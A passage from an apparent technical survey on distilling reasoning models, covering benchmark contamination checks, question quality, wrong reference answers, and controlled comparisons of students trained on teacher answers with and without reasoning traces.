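Fan and colleagues searched by meaning instead, much as Ahmad and colleagues did for programming problems. They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to check whether any of the five test questions most similar to each question was a paraphrase of it. This flagged 66,000 of the 1.1 million questions in the public version of NaturalReasoning, or about 6%. The rate is higher than 0.026% partly because they checked 13 benchmarks instead of four, and the model may also have flagged some questions that only covered the same fact as a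 test question. The same method removed about a quarter of the biology and medicine questions from their own TextbookReasoning, but only 4% of the mathematics questions.

Removing the flagged questions barely changed the average score of models trained on NaturalReasoning (57.13% to 57.44%) or TextbookReasoning (58.57% to 58.33%), so the overlap doesn't seem to have inflated these scores much. The average fell more for SCP-116K, a collection of science problems from the web, from 55.31% to 53.68%.

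Other experiments have found larger effects. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for items with the same content as test questions but different wording. It found at least one match for 76% of the CodeForces programming problems and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. Its definition of a match is broad and includes more general problems that the same algorithm solves. Filtering for shared runs of 13 words would have removed only 6.09% of the CodeForces matches and 0.10% of the MBPP matches. Combining all the methods tried on each benchmark would have removed 10.87% and 0.57%.

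Spiesberger and colleagues also trained models on data in which four items in 10,000 were reworded test questions, the rate they estimated for real data. On MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, accuracy on questions that had no reworded copy in the training data rose by 10 to 11 points. Their controlled experiments suggest that the models learned something specific to the benchmark, because scores on related tests mostly didn't rise. The effect varied between benchmarks, which may be why Fan and colleagues saw so little of it.

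The tool described in *Olmo 3* (2025) matches the question, the answer and any passage separately, so a match in the answer can support a weaker match in a short or edited question. It still relies on shared runs of words. When Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced the procedure, it removed 5.83% of the CodeForces matches and 0.10% of the MBPP matches.

### Missing passages and questions without an answer

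A model that writes questions from a passage can easily produce ones the student can't answer without seeing it, such as "How long did the first filling take?" for the passage about the village tank. The recipe in *Inject, Align, Recover* (2026) forbids wording such as "this", "above" and "according to the text", then has a model check that each question makes sense on its own. The check is needed because the ban wouldn't catch the question about the first filling, which contains none of these words.

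In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical research questions taken from documents, a judge model found that 51.6% of the questions could be understood without their source when first extracted. After a rewriting pass, 85.4% of a sample of 500 could. The rate for exam questions may be quite different, but a single instruction to make questions self-contained probably leaves many that are not.

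Making questions harder can make the problem worse. Sun, Duan and colleagues (2026) point out in *The WoW* that a harder question with no added context tends to be underspecified, while added context can turn the exercise into looking up the answer. Their audit checks that a question defines every symbol and supplies the values for every calculation. One of NaturalReasoning's sample questions would fail this audit because it asks for an estimate of an asteroid's velocity but gives no values for the frequencies or angles that the calculation needs.

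Reasoning models are poor at rejecting such questions. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested models on 20 datasets that included underspecified questions and false premises, and found that reasoning training made models 24% worse on average at declining to answer. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models detect internally that a problem can't be solved, but often don't indicate this in their output. If the teacher's trace contains a doubt about the question but the teacher answers anyway, stripping the trace removes that doubt from the training data.

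### Wrong reference answers

Reference answers can be used to filter out bad responses only if the references are correct. Fan and colleagues criticize references taken from the web, which now contains a lot of AI-generated text. Their own reference answers come from textbooks, which are a better source, but DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them. For NaturalReasoning, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the questions, the reference answers and the responses, so a reference and a response can agree because both contain the same mistake.

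Yuan and colleagues compared responses with reference answers on 12,349 questions similar to those in GPQA, and they matched on 7,646. The remaining 38% include wrong references, wrong responses and questions with more than one reasonable answer, and the comparison doesn't distinguish between these cases. Training on only the matching pairs raised the average score on two benchmarks from 40.87% to 41.11%, too small a gain to show that the filtering helped.

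Questions that a strong model always gets wrong may have incorrect reference answers. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that this is often the cause and discards such questions. This also removes some questions that are just too hard for the model, which may be the ones the builder most wants to keep.

### The topics in the source

The mix of subjects in the questions also depends on the mix in the documents. Corneil and Tramel found medicine and health heavily over-represented in their web collection. They corrected this by taking passages in turn from eight broad subjects, and within each subject from narrower library-style categories such as light, heat and electricity.

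When questions are extracted from books, the balance of subjects depends on where authors print exercises. In TextbookReasoning, computer science supplied 47% of the books but less than 3% of the questions, while mathematics supplied 12% of the books and 65% of the questions. Deduplication and decontamination changed this little, so a builder who wants an even mix has to sample for it.

### Testing the questions by distillation

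Yuan and colleagues tested their dataset by fine-tuning the base model Llama-3.1-8B on 500,000 to 2.8 million examples. They compared the dataset with WebInstruct and two mathematics sets, NuminaMath and OpenMathInstruct-2. The table gives accuracy in percent with the smallest and largest amounts of data. NuminaMath has fewer than a million problems, so it has only one result.

| Training data | Examples | MATH | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
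|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebInstruct | 500,000 | 9.60 | 29.02 | 29.44 |
| WebInstruct | 2.8 million | 14.46 | 26.12 | 37.54 |
| NuminaMath | 500,000 | 49.53 | 13.84 | 42.36 |
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | 500,000 | 50.83 | 25.60 | 32.16 |
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | 2.8 million | 59.25 | 26.45 | 31.99 |
| NaturalReasoning | 500,000 | 45.17 | 26.64 | 43.47 |
| NaturalReasoning | 2.8 million | 55.55 | 30.13 | 46.71 |

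NaturalReasoning had the best average at both sizes. With 1.5 million examples, its student also beat Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's own tuned version. OpenMathInstruct-2 was better on MATH, but its students didn't improve on MMLU-Pro with more data.

The GPQA scores are weak evidence of scientific knowledge, because most of the students scored close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The NuminaMath student scored 13.84%, well below chance, which suggests that it often failed to name an option. When Yuan and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, the NaturalReasoning student also fell below chance on GPQA, with 21.35% after 1.5 million examples, while the WebInstruct student scored 29.76%. NaturalReasoning still led on MATH and MMLU-Pro.

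These comparisons also mix the effects of the questions and the teacher. GPT-4o wrote or rewrote the NuminaMath solutions, Llama-3.1-405B those in OpenMathInstruct-2, and Llama-3.3-70B the NaturalReasoning responses. A further experiment avoided this by using DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher throughout, with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the student. Training on 1,000 random NaturalReasoning questions worked as well as, or slightly better than, training on LIMO or s1K-1.1, two small sets of carefully selected questions. Scores kept rising with 10,000 and then 100,000 questions. The responses averaged 4,430 tokens and included R1's long reasoning, so the result applies to the questions when paired with full reasoning traces.

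## DeepSeek-R1's answers to 1.3 million prompts

The comparisons between NaturalReasoning and other datasets changed the questions and usually the teacher too. In an April 2025 experiment, Wang and colleagues, whose paper supplied the notation $T$ and $A$, kept the questions fixed and changed only the responses. They compared a reasoning model's answers, without the reasoning, to three other kinds of response that a dataset builder could use.

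They collected about 1.3 million prompts from open datasets covering mathematics, code, science, general questions, instruction following and tool use. They paired these prompts with four kinds of response:

- the original response in the source dataset;
- DeepSeek-R1's answer part alone, $A$;
- a summary of R1's trace followed by its answer part, $S \oplus A$, where a small chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote the summary $S$ from $T$;
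- a response from DeepSeek-V3-0324, a chat model from the same company that writes no separate trace.

They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on each set for three epochs with the same settings. The first five rows of the table are percentages, and the last two are GPT-4's grades, out of 10, for the student's chat replies.

| Benchmark | Original | R1 answer | Summary + R1 answer | V3 answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
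| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 34.3 | 40.3 | 47.7 | 47.9 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 83.7 | 92.2 | 91.4 | 90.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 82.5 | 82.5 | 81.0 | 70.1 |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 80.5 | 90.9 | 86.0 | 90.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions exactly) | 73.4 | 76.9 | 61.2 | 76.6 |
| AlignBench (chat in Chinese) | 6.2 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| MT-bench (chat in English) | 7.7 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 8.2 |

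R1's answers, with the reasoning removed, were better training data than the original responses. The student model gained 6 points on GPQA-Diamond, 8.5 on GSM8K and 10.4 on HumanEval, and lost only 0.1 on MT-bench.

On GPQA-Diamond, however, training on V3's answers gave an even higher score than training on R1's, 47.9% against 40.3%. V3's answers also led on both chat benchmarks and came within two points of R1's on GSM8K, HumanEval and IFEval. Using V3 also avoids generating long reasoning traces only to delete them.

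V3-0324 is a non-reasoning model only in that it has no separate reasoning trace. DeepSeek (2025) advertised a "major boost in reasoning performance" over the earlier V3. According to 51CTO's *DeepSeek-V3* (2025), an article on a Chinese technology site, the company borrowed reinforcement learning techniques from R1's training, and the model's GPQA score rose from 59.1% to 68.4%. So both teachers could reason well, and the main difference for the student was probably whether the teacher wrote its reasoning in a separate trace or in the answer itself.

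None of the four sets included the full traces. The same team had already trained Qwen2.5-32B on full traces from R1 and other sources, and that model scored 64.3% on GPQA-Diamond (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *1.4 Million Open-Source Distilled Reasoning Dataset to Empower Large Language Model Training*). That is 24 points above the student trained on R1's answers, but the comparison isn't controlled. The earlier dataset favoured harder prompts and had stricter checks on the responses, and its student could write up to 32,768 tokens per question instead of 16,384.

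### Were R1's answers too terse?

Wang and colleagues explain the chat scores by the terseness of R1's answer parts. The same explanation would account for the GPQA result.

The set with summaries is the best evidence for this. It contains the same answer parts as the R1 set, so the added summaries must account for the difference of 7.4 points on GPQA-Diamond and 0.3 on each chat benchmark. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the summaries and could hardly have solved most of the harder questions itself, so their useful content presumably came from R1's trace. Wang and colleagues concede that a summary loses some of the trace's detail.

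V3's results fit the same explanation, because a model without a trace has to reason in its visible response. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) measured the earlier V3's chain of thought under seven kinds of prompt and found median lengths from 1,247 to 1,804 characters, or roughly 200 to 300 words. When a student model is trained on such responses, its training data includes all of that text.

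*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports a similar finding for web agents, which are models that operate websites. It describes a 9-billion-parameter student trained on a stronger model's recorded sessions. The student did worse when the teacher had a larger thinking budget, scoring only 24.4%. The paper's hypothesis is that the teacher deliberated more internally and put less of its deliberation in the text the student could learn from, but nobody tested this directly.

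The mathematics results don't fit so well. If R1's answer parts had been little more than bare results, the student should have done badly on GSM8K, but it scored 92.2%, the highest of the four. Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, tested 13 models on GSM8K, requiring them to answer immediately, typically within about ten tokens. The best scored 60.58%, and Qwen3.5-27B, a newer model of about the same size as the student, scored 46.70%. The student must therefore have been writing out its working, and it most likely learned to do so from R1's answers.

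For code, a short answer part loses little, because Wang and colleagues told R1 to put its final answer in a Python code block and the answer part therefore contained the whole program. Adding a summary lowered the HumanEval score from 90.9% to 86.0%, which is eight fewer of the 164 problems solved.

R1's answers were therefore probably too short for some subjects, such as science, and adequate for others. Wang and colleagues could have checked this by counting the tokens in $A$ for each subject, but they report no lengths and include no sample answers.

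Their prompt may also have caused part of the problem, since asking for the reasoning and the answer in separate tags nearly amounts to asking for an answer without an explanation. Wang and colleagues suggest asking the teacher to include the essential steps in its final answer instead. This would remove the need for the summarizing model and might represent the reasoning more faithfully, but they didn't try it.

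The two teachers also differ in more than how much working they show. *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, by the same team, collected verified responses from three reasoning models to the same 1.89 million queries, traces included, and found that the students' results depended on which teacher had written the responses. Some of V3's advantage over R1 could likewise come from its style or its choice of method. Training on the summary set gave almost the same GPQA score as training on V3's answers, which suggests that visible working explains most of the gap, but two different causes could also have produced similar scores by chance.

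### Why the summaries hurt instruction following

Adding the summaries lowered the IFEval score by 15.7 points, from 76.9% to 61.2%. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, a fixed number of paragraphs or a ban on commas. Wang and colleagues used the strict score for whole prompts, so a reply passes only if it follows every instruction in the prompt.

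Suppose a user asks for a reply of exactly two sentences. R1 thinks at length and then writes two sentences. The summarizing model condenses R1's thinking into, say, four sentences, and the builder puts them in front of R1's reply. The training example now shows a six-sentence reply to a request for two. Adding the summary also breaks instructions to reply only in JSON, to use lower-case letters throughout or to open with a particular phrase.

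A student model trained on such data can fail in two ways. It may put a summary before an answer that would have passed on its own, so the checker rejects the whole reply. Or it may have learned to ignore such instructions from thousands of examples that violate them. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the changed answer format but don't separate these cases. Scoring only the text after the summary would separate them.

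A dataset builder could avoid much of the damage by adding summaries only for prompts that require step-by-step reasoning, such as science questions, and leaving R1's answer unchanged when the user specifies a format. The results in the table support this, because the summaries greatly improved the GPQA-Diamond score and slightly improved the chat score, but lowered the other four.

Cutting a trace off is a worse way to shorten it than summarizing it. In the web-agent experiments, the teacher's reasoning averaged 1,011 characters per block. Students trained on the full blocks completed 41.5% of the tasks in WebArena, a set of simulated websites, and students trained with no reasoning completed 33.6%. Students trained on blocks cut to 500 characters completed 31.0%, and cutting the blocks to 250 characters lowered this to 26.8%. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*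 suggests that the students trained on cut blocks learned to produce reasoning that breaks off mid-thought.

### Discrepancies and missing controls

In their discussion, Wang and colleagues write that R1's answers did marginally worse than the original responses on AlignBench and MT-bench. Their table shows a fall on MT-bench, from 7.7 to 7.6, but a rise on AlignBench, from 6.2 to 6.9. If the table is right, training on R1's answers with the reasoning removed didn't damage chat ability in general, since the only evidence of damage is the small fall on MT-bench. It would still be unclear why R1's answers improved chat less than V3's did.

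The paper's conclusion also lists instruction following among the areas where summaries can excel, but the summary student had the lowest IFEval score of the four.

The student trained on V3's answers scored only 70.1% on MMLU, the strangest result in the table and one the paper's text doesn't mention. The other three students scored between 81.0% and 82.5%. Gaps in V3's own knowledge can't explain the low score, since DeepSeek reports that V3-0324 scored 81.2% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test. It would also be odd for a student to forget so much general knowledge and still come first in graduate-level science.

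A scoring problem seems more likely. The V3 student may have explained its choice at length, as V3 does, and the scoring program may have failed to find the option letter. But the summary student presumably wrote extra text too, and it still scored 81.0%. Reading a few dozen of the V3 student's replies would probably have shown whether scoring was the problem.

Wang and colleagues trained only one model on each set, so their results don't show how much the scores would vary between training runs. GPQA-Diamond also has only 198 questions. They sampled eight answers to each, which reduces the randomness in the answers but not the uncertainty from having so few questions. For a score near 40%, the standard error from that uncertainty is up to about 3.5 points. The 7.6-point gap between V3's answers and R1's is probably real, since the students answered the same questions, but its size is uncertain.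 The 0.2-point difference between V3's answers and the summaries is too small to be meaningful.

The table also doesn't include scores for Qwen2.5-32B before training, so readers can compare the four kinds of response but can't tell whether any of them improved the model. Training on the original responses and on R1's answers gave the same MMLU score, perhaps because the model kept what it knew from pretraining.

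### Putting the explanation after the answer

A summary in front of the answer makes the user wait for it and can break the requested format. Sin and colleagues tested the opposite order, in which the model gives the short answer $s$ first and then an explanation $E$:

$$p(s, E \mid Q) = p(s \mid Q)\, p(E \mid Q, s)$$

The model can't use the text of $E$ to find $s$, because it hasn't written $E$ yet. But generation can stop as soon as the short answer is complete, so the explanation need not take any extra compute. This might also avoid the problem with IFEval, though Sin and colleagues didn't run that benchmark.

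The first test compared two prompts without any training. One was to state the final answer immediately, and the other was to state it immediately and justify it. Across 13 models and nine benchmarks, asking for a justification improved accuracy in 99 of 117 combinations.

The average relative improvement was 15.57%, but many of the starting scores were very low, which makes relative gains look large. Llama-3.3-70B rose from 19.78% to 28.73% on AMC 8, a mathematics competition for schoolchildren, but most gains in mathematics were much smaller. On GSM8K, the ten open-weight models' scores changed by between −1.67 and +2.20 points. The largest gain was on GPQA, where Qwen3.5-9B rose from 43.60% to 58.65%.

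According to Sin and colleagues, text that comes after an answer can improve it because a model processing one token already computes some of what it will need for later ones, so having to justify the answer affects how the model arrives at it. To test this, they had three models follow the answer with a summary or a statement of confidence instead of a justification. The table gives the three models' average accuracy, with the direct-answer column calculated from their individual scores.

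| Benchmark | Answer only | Then a summary | Then confidence | Then a justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 33.71% | 32.59% | 34.53% | 35.88% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41.61% | 43.54% | 44.40% | 45.26% |
| GSM8K | 20.77% | 20.24% | 21.05% | 21.76% |

Asking for a justification gave the highest score on every benchmark, as the explanation predicts. But on MMLU-Pro, asking for a summary instead produced more than half of the gain, so part of the effect there seems to come from asking for any further text.

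Sin and colleagues also trained ten models to explain their answers, using about 3,500 mathematics problems. The loss covered only the explanation:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{|E|} \log p_\theta(e_i \mid Q, s, e_{<i})$$

Here $e_i$ is the $i$-th token of $E$. The student reads the short answer but never has to predict it. This is close to the reverse of training on bare answers, where the short answer is the only thing the student predicts. The trained models beat direct answering in 82 of 90 combinations and beat the prompt alone in 66. Outside mathematics, they beat direct answering in 25 of the 30 combinations.

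Sin and colleagues got worse results in all nine comparisons they ran, by 0.80 to 4.17 points, when they included the short answer in the loss, as ordinary SFT does. They used three random seeds for each comparison, so this finding is firmer than most. In four of the nine, the model trained this way also scored lower than the untrained model did when answering directly. A builder who adds explanations after the answers should therefore mask the answers as well.

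Who wrote the explanations also mattered, at least on one benchmark. Mistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, scored 45.17% on GPQA after training on its own explanations, 38.43% after training on its own rewording of a stronger model's explanations, and 36.40% after training on the stronger model's original text. It had scored 37.75% with direct answers before any training, so the stronger model's text made it slightly worse. Sin and colleagues suggest that a model learns better from text in its own style. On the other three benchmarks they tested, the three versions scored within about a point of each other, so the evidence against using a stronger model's explanations comes from one model and one test.

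Earlier attempts to put the answer first had mixed results. Sin and colleagues cite work in which small student models learned from a teacher's explanations placed after the answer. They also cite two studies of vision tasks in which this order did worse than no reasoning.

Explaining an answer afterwards is also a poor substitute for working through the problem first. Qwen3.5-27B scored 30.67% on AMC 8 when it justified its answers afterwards with thinking switched off, and 92.16% with thinking on and no justification. Sin and colleagues acknowledge that the method remains limited on problems that require a long search.

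A builder could combine the two by letting the teacher reason, asking for a short answer followed by a justification, and removing the reasoning trace. The justification would draw on all of the teacher's reasoning. Sin and colleagues tested such prompts on reasoning models but didn't train students on the outputs.

When they told Qwen3-8B to state its answer immediately, it left its think block empty on 78% of the AMC 8 questions, even with thinking on, and scored 23.51%. Asking it to justify the answer as well raised the score to 91.79%. A dataset builder who asks a reasoning model for short answers may therefore get answers with no reasoning behind them. Counting the empty think blocks before removing the reasoning would reveal the problem.

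## Training with and without traces: two controlled comparisons

Wang and colleagues' experiment on 1.3 million prompts didn't include a student trained on R1's full traces, so it couldn't show what a student loses without them. Two other studies include such a student. For *NaturalThoughts*, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 answer questions from NaturalReasoning, then trained the same student model on answers with traces, answers without traces, and mixtures of the two. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one teacher answer every prompt twice, once with thinking on and once with it off.

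### NaturalThoughts: the same answers with the trace removed

The student was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model without a thinking mode. Li and colleagues apparently used 10,000 questions, since the full-trace score matches the one they report elsewhere for that amount of data. They ended each question with an instruction to think carefully if the example included a trace, or to answer directly if it didn't. Both instructions included a suggested number of words.

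They then tested each student in up to three ways: telling it to answer directly, telling it to think carefully, or telling it to think and writing the opening think tag for it, which forces a trace. The table gives accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets.

| Training data | Told to answer directly | Told to think | Forced to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 34.0% (321) | 32.4% (541) | – |
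| Full traces | 36.3% (5,134) | 37.3% (7,817) | 37.6% (8,741) |
| Traces for a random 20% | 31.2% (511) | 31.8% (1,056) | 34.7% (8,642) |
| Traces for a random 40% | 31.8% (847) | 33.2% (1,643) | 36.7% (9,155) |
| Traces for a random 60% | 34.1% (730) | 35.3% (1,683) | 37.5% (7,140) |
| Traces for hard questions (36%) | 34.5% (799) | 35.1% (2,033) | 38.9% (7,562) |

The student scored 29.0% before training, so answer-only training added 5.0 points and full-trace training added 8.6, but the full-trace student wrote 27 times as many tokens. The answer-only student could answer the same question 27 times with the tokens the full-trace student uses to answer it once. A vote over those answers, like the one Yu and colleagues used to filter their data, might close some of the gap, but Li and colleagues didn't try it.

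The paper's text reports a 4.6% loss from removing the traces, but its table shows 37.6% with them and 34.0% without, a drop of 3.6 points, or 9.6% in relative terms. The 4.6 is probably a mistake, because the paper's other comparison, that responses were 27 times shorter, matches the table.

Li and colleagues averaged 24 runs over the test, so sampling adds little randomness to the scores. But a 3.6-point difference on 198 questions is only about seven questions, and each row of the table seems to come from a single trained model. They compared the two kinds of training only on this benchmark and at this one dataset size. With full traces, the score kept rising as they added data, to 42.5% with 100,000 examples and 48.3% with 500,000. Nobody knows whether a student trained on answers alone would have improved as much.

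The loss can be far larger when the answers contain less. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tests a way for a provider to rewrite its traces so that they make poor training data. One way around this defence is to train on the final answers alone. Llama-3.2-3B scored 5.2% on GSM8K after such training, against 57.7% after training on the original traces and 8.6% on the rewritten ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 6.1% with final answers and 74.9% with the original traces. These final answers were probably bare results, while R1's answer parts in *NaturalThoughts* were long enough for a short derivation. Guessing alone also gives about 25% on GPQA-Diamond, so scores there have less room to fall.

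### Why the answer-only student could not think longer

Telling the answer-only student to think carefully made its responses about two-thirds longer, and its score fell from 34.0% to 32.4%. The drop is small enough to be chance, but the extra length didn't improve the score.

The training data explains this fairly well. Every example paired an instruction to answer directly with one of R1's finished answers, so the student never saw what should follow an instruction to think. It also had no thinking mode from earlier training. Like the stripped answer in the pump example, R1's answers contain only the steps that R1 kept. A student trained on thousands of such answers can write a longer one, but it has seen few examples of using the extra length to test a result or try a second method.

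A student model that could already reason may behave differently. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) trained a Qwen3 model on a puzzle dataset without traces. Turning thinking on or off at test time still made a large difference to its scores on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, much larger than the difference between the training settings being compared. The traces it wrote with thinking on came from its earlier training, because the puzzle data had none.

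The full-trace student had the opposite problem and wrote 5,134 tokens on average even when told to answer directly. Each student answered more or less in the style of its training examples, regardless of the prompt.

### Keeping the traces for hard questions

Training on a mix of examples with and without traces can produce one model that can both answer directly and reason at length. Li and colleagues first kept the traces for a random share of questions. The resulting student models wrote a few hundred tokens when told to answer directly and several thousand when forced to think.

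They then kept traces only for questions where a trace was more likely to matter. They compared R1's response to each question with one from Llama-3.3-70B, which writes no long trace. If the two responses disagreed, they treated the question as hard and kept R1's trace. Otherwise they kept only R1's answer. Traces remained in 36% of the examples. The student trained on this mix scored 38.9% when forced to think, 1.3 points more than the student trained on full traces in every example.

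That lead is two or three questions, which is within the noise. The comparison with random mixing is more convincing. Keeping a random 40% of the traces gave 36.7%, so choosing which traces to keep added about two points for almost the same compute.

Disagreement is a rough measure of difficulty. Two models can also disagree because R1 is wrong, because the question has several reasonable answers, or because the judge misreads one of the responses. The judge here was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same small model used as the student. Even so, the questions it picked out were useful for training. A student trained with full traces on 10,000 questions scored 39.7% when the models disagreed on all of them and 37.5% when they agreed on all of them. The mixture's success may therefore come mostly from the hard questions, and the answer-only examples may do little more than shorten the student's responses.

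The answer-only examples may even hurt reasoning. A student trained on just 1,000 random traces scored 37.1%, while one trained on 10,000 examples, of which 20% (about 2,000) had traces, scored only 34.7%. The comparison isn't exact, because the first student trained for ten epochs and the second for six. Training on only the hard questions' traces would have shown the effect of the answer-only examples.

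The mixture offers little to someone who only wants short responses. When told to answer directly, the student trained on the mixture scored 34.5% with 799 tokens, while the student trained only on answers scored 34.0% with 321.

Li and colleagues also tried to shorten responses by lowering the length limit on training examples from 16,384 to 8,192 tokens. The full-trace student then wrote 372 tokens and scored 32.1% when told to answer directly, and wrote 440 tokens and scored 32.5% when told to think. The answer-only student's responses were shorter and more accurate than both, so for responses of this length, removing the traces works better than training on shorter ones.

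### A teacher with thinking switched off

Boizard and colleagues used Qwen3-235B-A22B as the teacher. They took 1.3 million general prompts from Infinity-Instruct and 300,000 mathematics prompts from NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron data. For each prompt, the teacher produced a direct answer and a reasoning trace with its answer, which gave 1.6 million pairs of responses. They then trained Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on either the direct answers or the traces with answers.

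According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), turning thinking off places an empty think block at the start of Qwen3's turn, and Qwen trained the model to respond directly after it. The direct answers are therefore draws from

$$p_{\text{off}}(A \mid Q) = p(A \mid Q, T = \varnothing)$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty trace. A stripped answer comes from the sum over real traces instead, even though the same weights produce both.

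Three of the prompts from Boizard and colleagues show how the two kinds of answer can differ. When asked whether a Canadian lottery launched in 1982 was popular in the 1970s, the model gives a two-sentence answer with thinking off. The answer after a trace reaches the same conclusion but also describes the earlier lotteries and explains more. When the prompt is a request for a material named in a passage, the two answers are almost identical. On a mathematics problem about the integer solutions of $xyz = 2003$, the thinking-off answer includes attempts to divide 2003 by small primes before the correct count, 12. That answer is 2,806 characters long in total, while the response with thinking on is 26,747.

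The main tests were 12 benchmarks in four groups, divided by subject (mathematics or general) and answer type (open-ended or multiple-choice). Three judge models extracted each final answer and voted on whether it matched the reference, so students weren't penalized for an unusual format. The table gives average accuracy in percent after training on the general prompts, first for direct answers and then for full traces.

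| Student | General, open-ended | General, multiple-choice | Maths, open-ended | Maths, multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24.9 / 41.3 | 49.6 / 43.5 | 17.7 / 22.4 | 28.6 / 29.9 |
| 1.5B | 37.0 / 60.5 | 65.2 / 65.0 | 24.1 / 43.7 | 41.2 / 56.1 |
| 3B | 52.2 / 64.7 | 72.0 / 75.6 | 39.9 / 55.4 | 60.3 / 70.9 |
| 7B | 56.4 / 70.4 | 79.1 / 84.2 | 45.0 / 66.3 | 63.9 / 85.7 |
| 14B | 66.1 / 74.2 | 82.3 / 90.4 | 53.6 / 74.7 | 76.2 / 90.9 |

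On open-ended questions, the 3B student trained on traces came close to the 14B student trained on direct answers. It was 1.8 points ahead in mathematics and 1.4 behind on general tasks. On multiple-choice questions, the 3B student was 5 to 7 points behind.

The result depends on the training prompts, however. With direct answers to the 300,000 mathematics prompts, the 14B student scored 66.3% on open-ended mathematics and the 7B student scored 59.6%. The 3B student trained on traces for the same prompts scored 57.5%. At every size, students trained on direct answers to the mathematics prompts scored higher than those trained on direct answers to the general prompts, even on general open-ended tasks. One possible reason is that the mathematics answers contain worked steps, while many of the general ones are only a sentence or two, and students copy that brevity. If so, part of the apparent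 benefit of traces in the table is due to the direct answers being very short.

### Where traces did not help

When students trained on the general prompts, traces helped in every case except on general multiple-choice questions for the two smallest students. On those questions, traces lowered the 0.5B student's score by 6.1 points and made little difference to the 1.5B student's.

After training on the mathematics prompts, traces hurt much more often. On general open-ended tasks, every student trained on traces did worse than the one trained on direct answers. The loss shrank from 23.6 points at 0.5B to 1.6 points at 14B. The 0.5B student even got worse at mathematics. Students trained on direct answers to the same prompts did not show this damage, so Boizard and colleagues attribute it to the reasoning format and not to the mathematics. A small model seems to need varied examples of reasoning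 before it can reason about other subjects, while training on direct answers to mathematics problems changes its other behavior little.

Across both sets of prompts, training with traces improved the score in 28 of 40 comparisons. Boizard and colleagues report the same main findings with a different teacher, Nemotron-Super-49B, and students from Google's Gemma 3 family, so the pattern isn't limited to Qwen.

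The general open-ended score includes IFEval, but the judges saw only the end of each response and had to ignore any thinking. They could easily miss a violation near the start, and these scores aren't comparable with the ones Wang and colleagues computed with a program.

### What the traces cost

Students of equal size don't cost the same to train or run. Boizard and colleagues estimate the cost in floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs:

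$$F_{\text{train}} = 3\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_{\text{forward}}(l_i)$$

$l_i$ is the length of the $i$-th training example, and $N$ is the number of examples. $F_{\text{forward}}$ is the compute needed for one pass through the model. It grows roughly in proportion to the model's size and the length of the text, plus a term that grows with the square of the length. The factor of 3 accounts for the extra compute needed to update the weights. Since the responses with traces were 5 to 20 times as long as the direct answers, the same compute could train a much larger student on direct answers.

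On general multiple-choice questions, a 7B student trained on direct answers performed about as well as a 3B student trained on traces, with a fifth of the training compute. On open-ended mathematics, a 7B student trained on direct answers matched a 1.5B student trained on traces, with 1.6 times less training compute. The 14B student is larger than the 3B student by about the same factor, so training it on direct answers probably also took less compute than training the 3B student on traces, although it has far more weights to store. These estimates leave out the compute needed to generate the teacher's traces.

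At inference, the students trained on traces wrote 7 to 15 times as much as those of the same size trained on direct answers, with the largest differences on multiple-choice questions. Some of that text was wasted, since incorrect responses were about twice as long as correct ones for the 0.5B student and 1.5 times as long for the 14B. Stopping long responses early saved text but caused an equivalent loss of accuracy.

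Boizard and colleagues plot accuracy against compute and identify the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both. Students trained on direct answers are on or near the frontier in most cases. Students trained on traces reach it on open-ended tasks at 7B parameters and above.

Boizard and colleagues describe the training-compute results inconsistently, though. They first write that no student trained on traces matched a direct-answer student of equal training compute at any size. Later they write that, from 7B upward, students trained on traces reliably reach the frontier for both training and use. The comparison is also hard to make for the largest students, because a direct-answer student that took as much compute to train as the 14B student with traces would need about 70 billion parameters or more, and they trained none above 14 billion. Beyond that size they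 have only curves fitted to the smaller models. Among the students they trained, the most accurate in every group had learned from traces.

A small student trained on traces is therefore the better option when memory is limited, because it is more accurate for its size. If users need quick replies, it is better to train a larger student on direct answers.

### How many traces are enough

Boizard and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of data. In one version, the student learned from direct answers first and traces afterwards. When only the last 25% of the examples had traces, the student got most of the gain on open-ended mathematics. It still wrote long responses, so this approach mainly reduces training compute.

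The other version shuffled the examples together. When 25% to 50% had traces, students improved at mathematics and their responses stayed short. Above 50%, the students began to reason at length on everything and the savings disappeared.

Li and colleagues' students didn't switch in this way. With traces in 60% of the examples, their student still wrote only 730 tokens when told to answer directly, presumably because every training example had indicated which kind of response to give. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* similarly puts a control token in front of each response.

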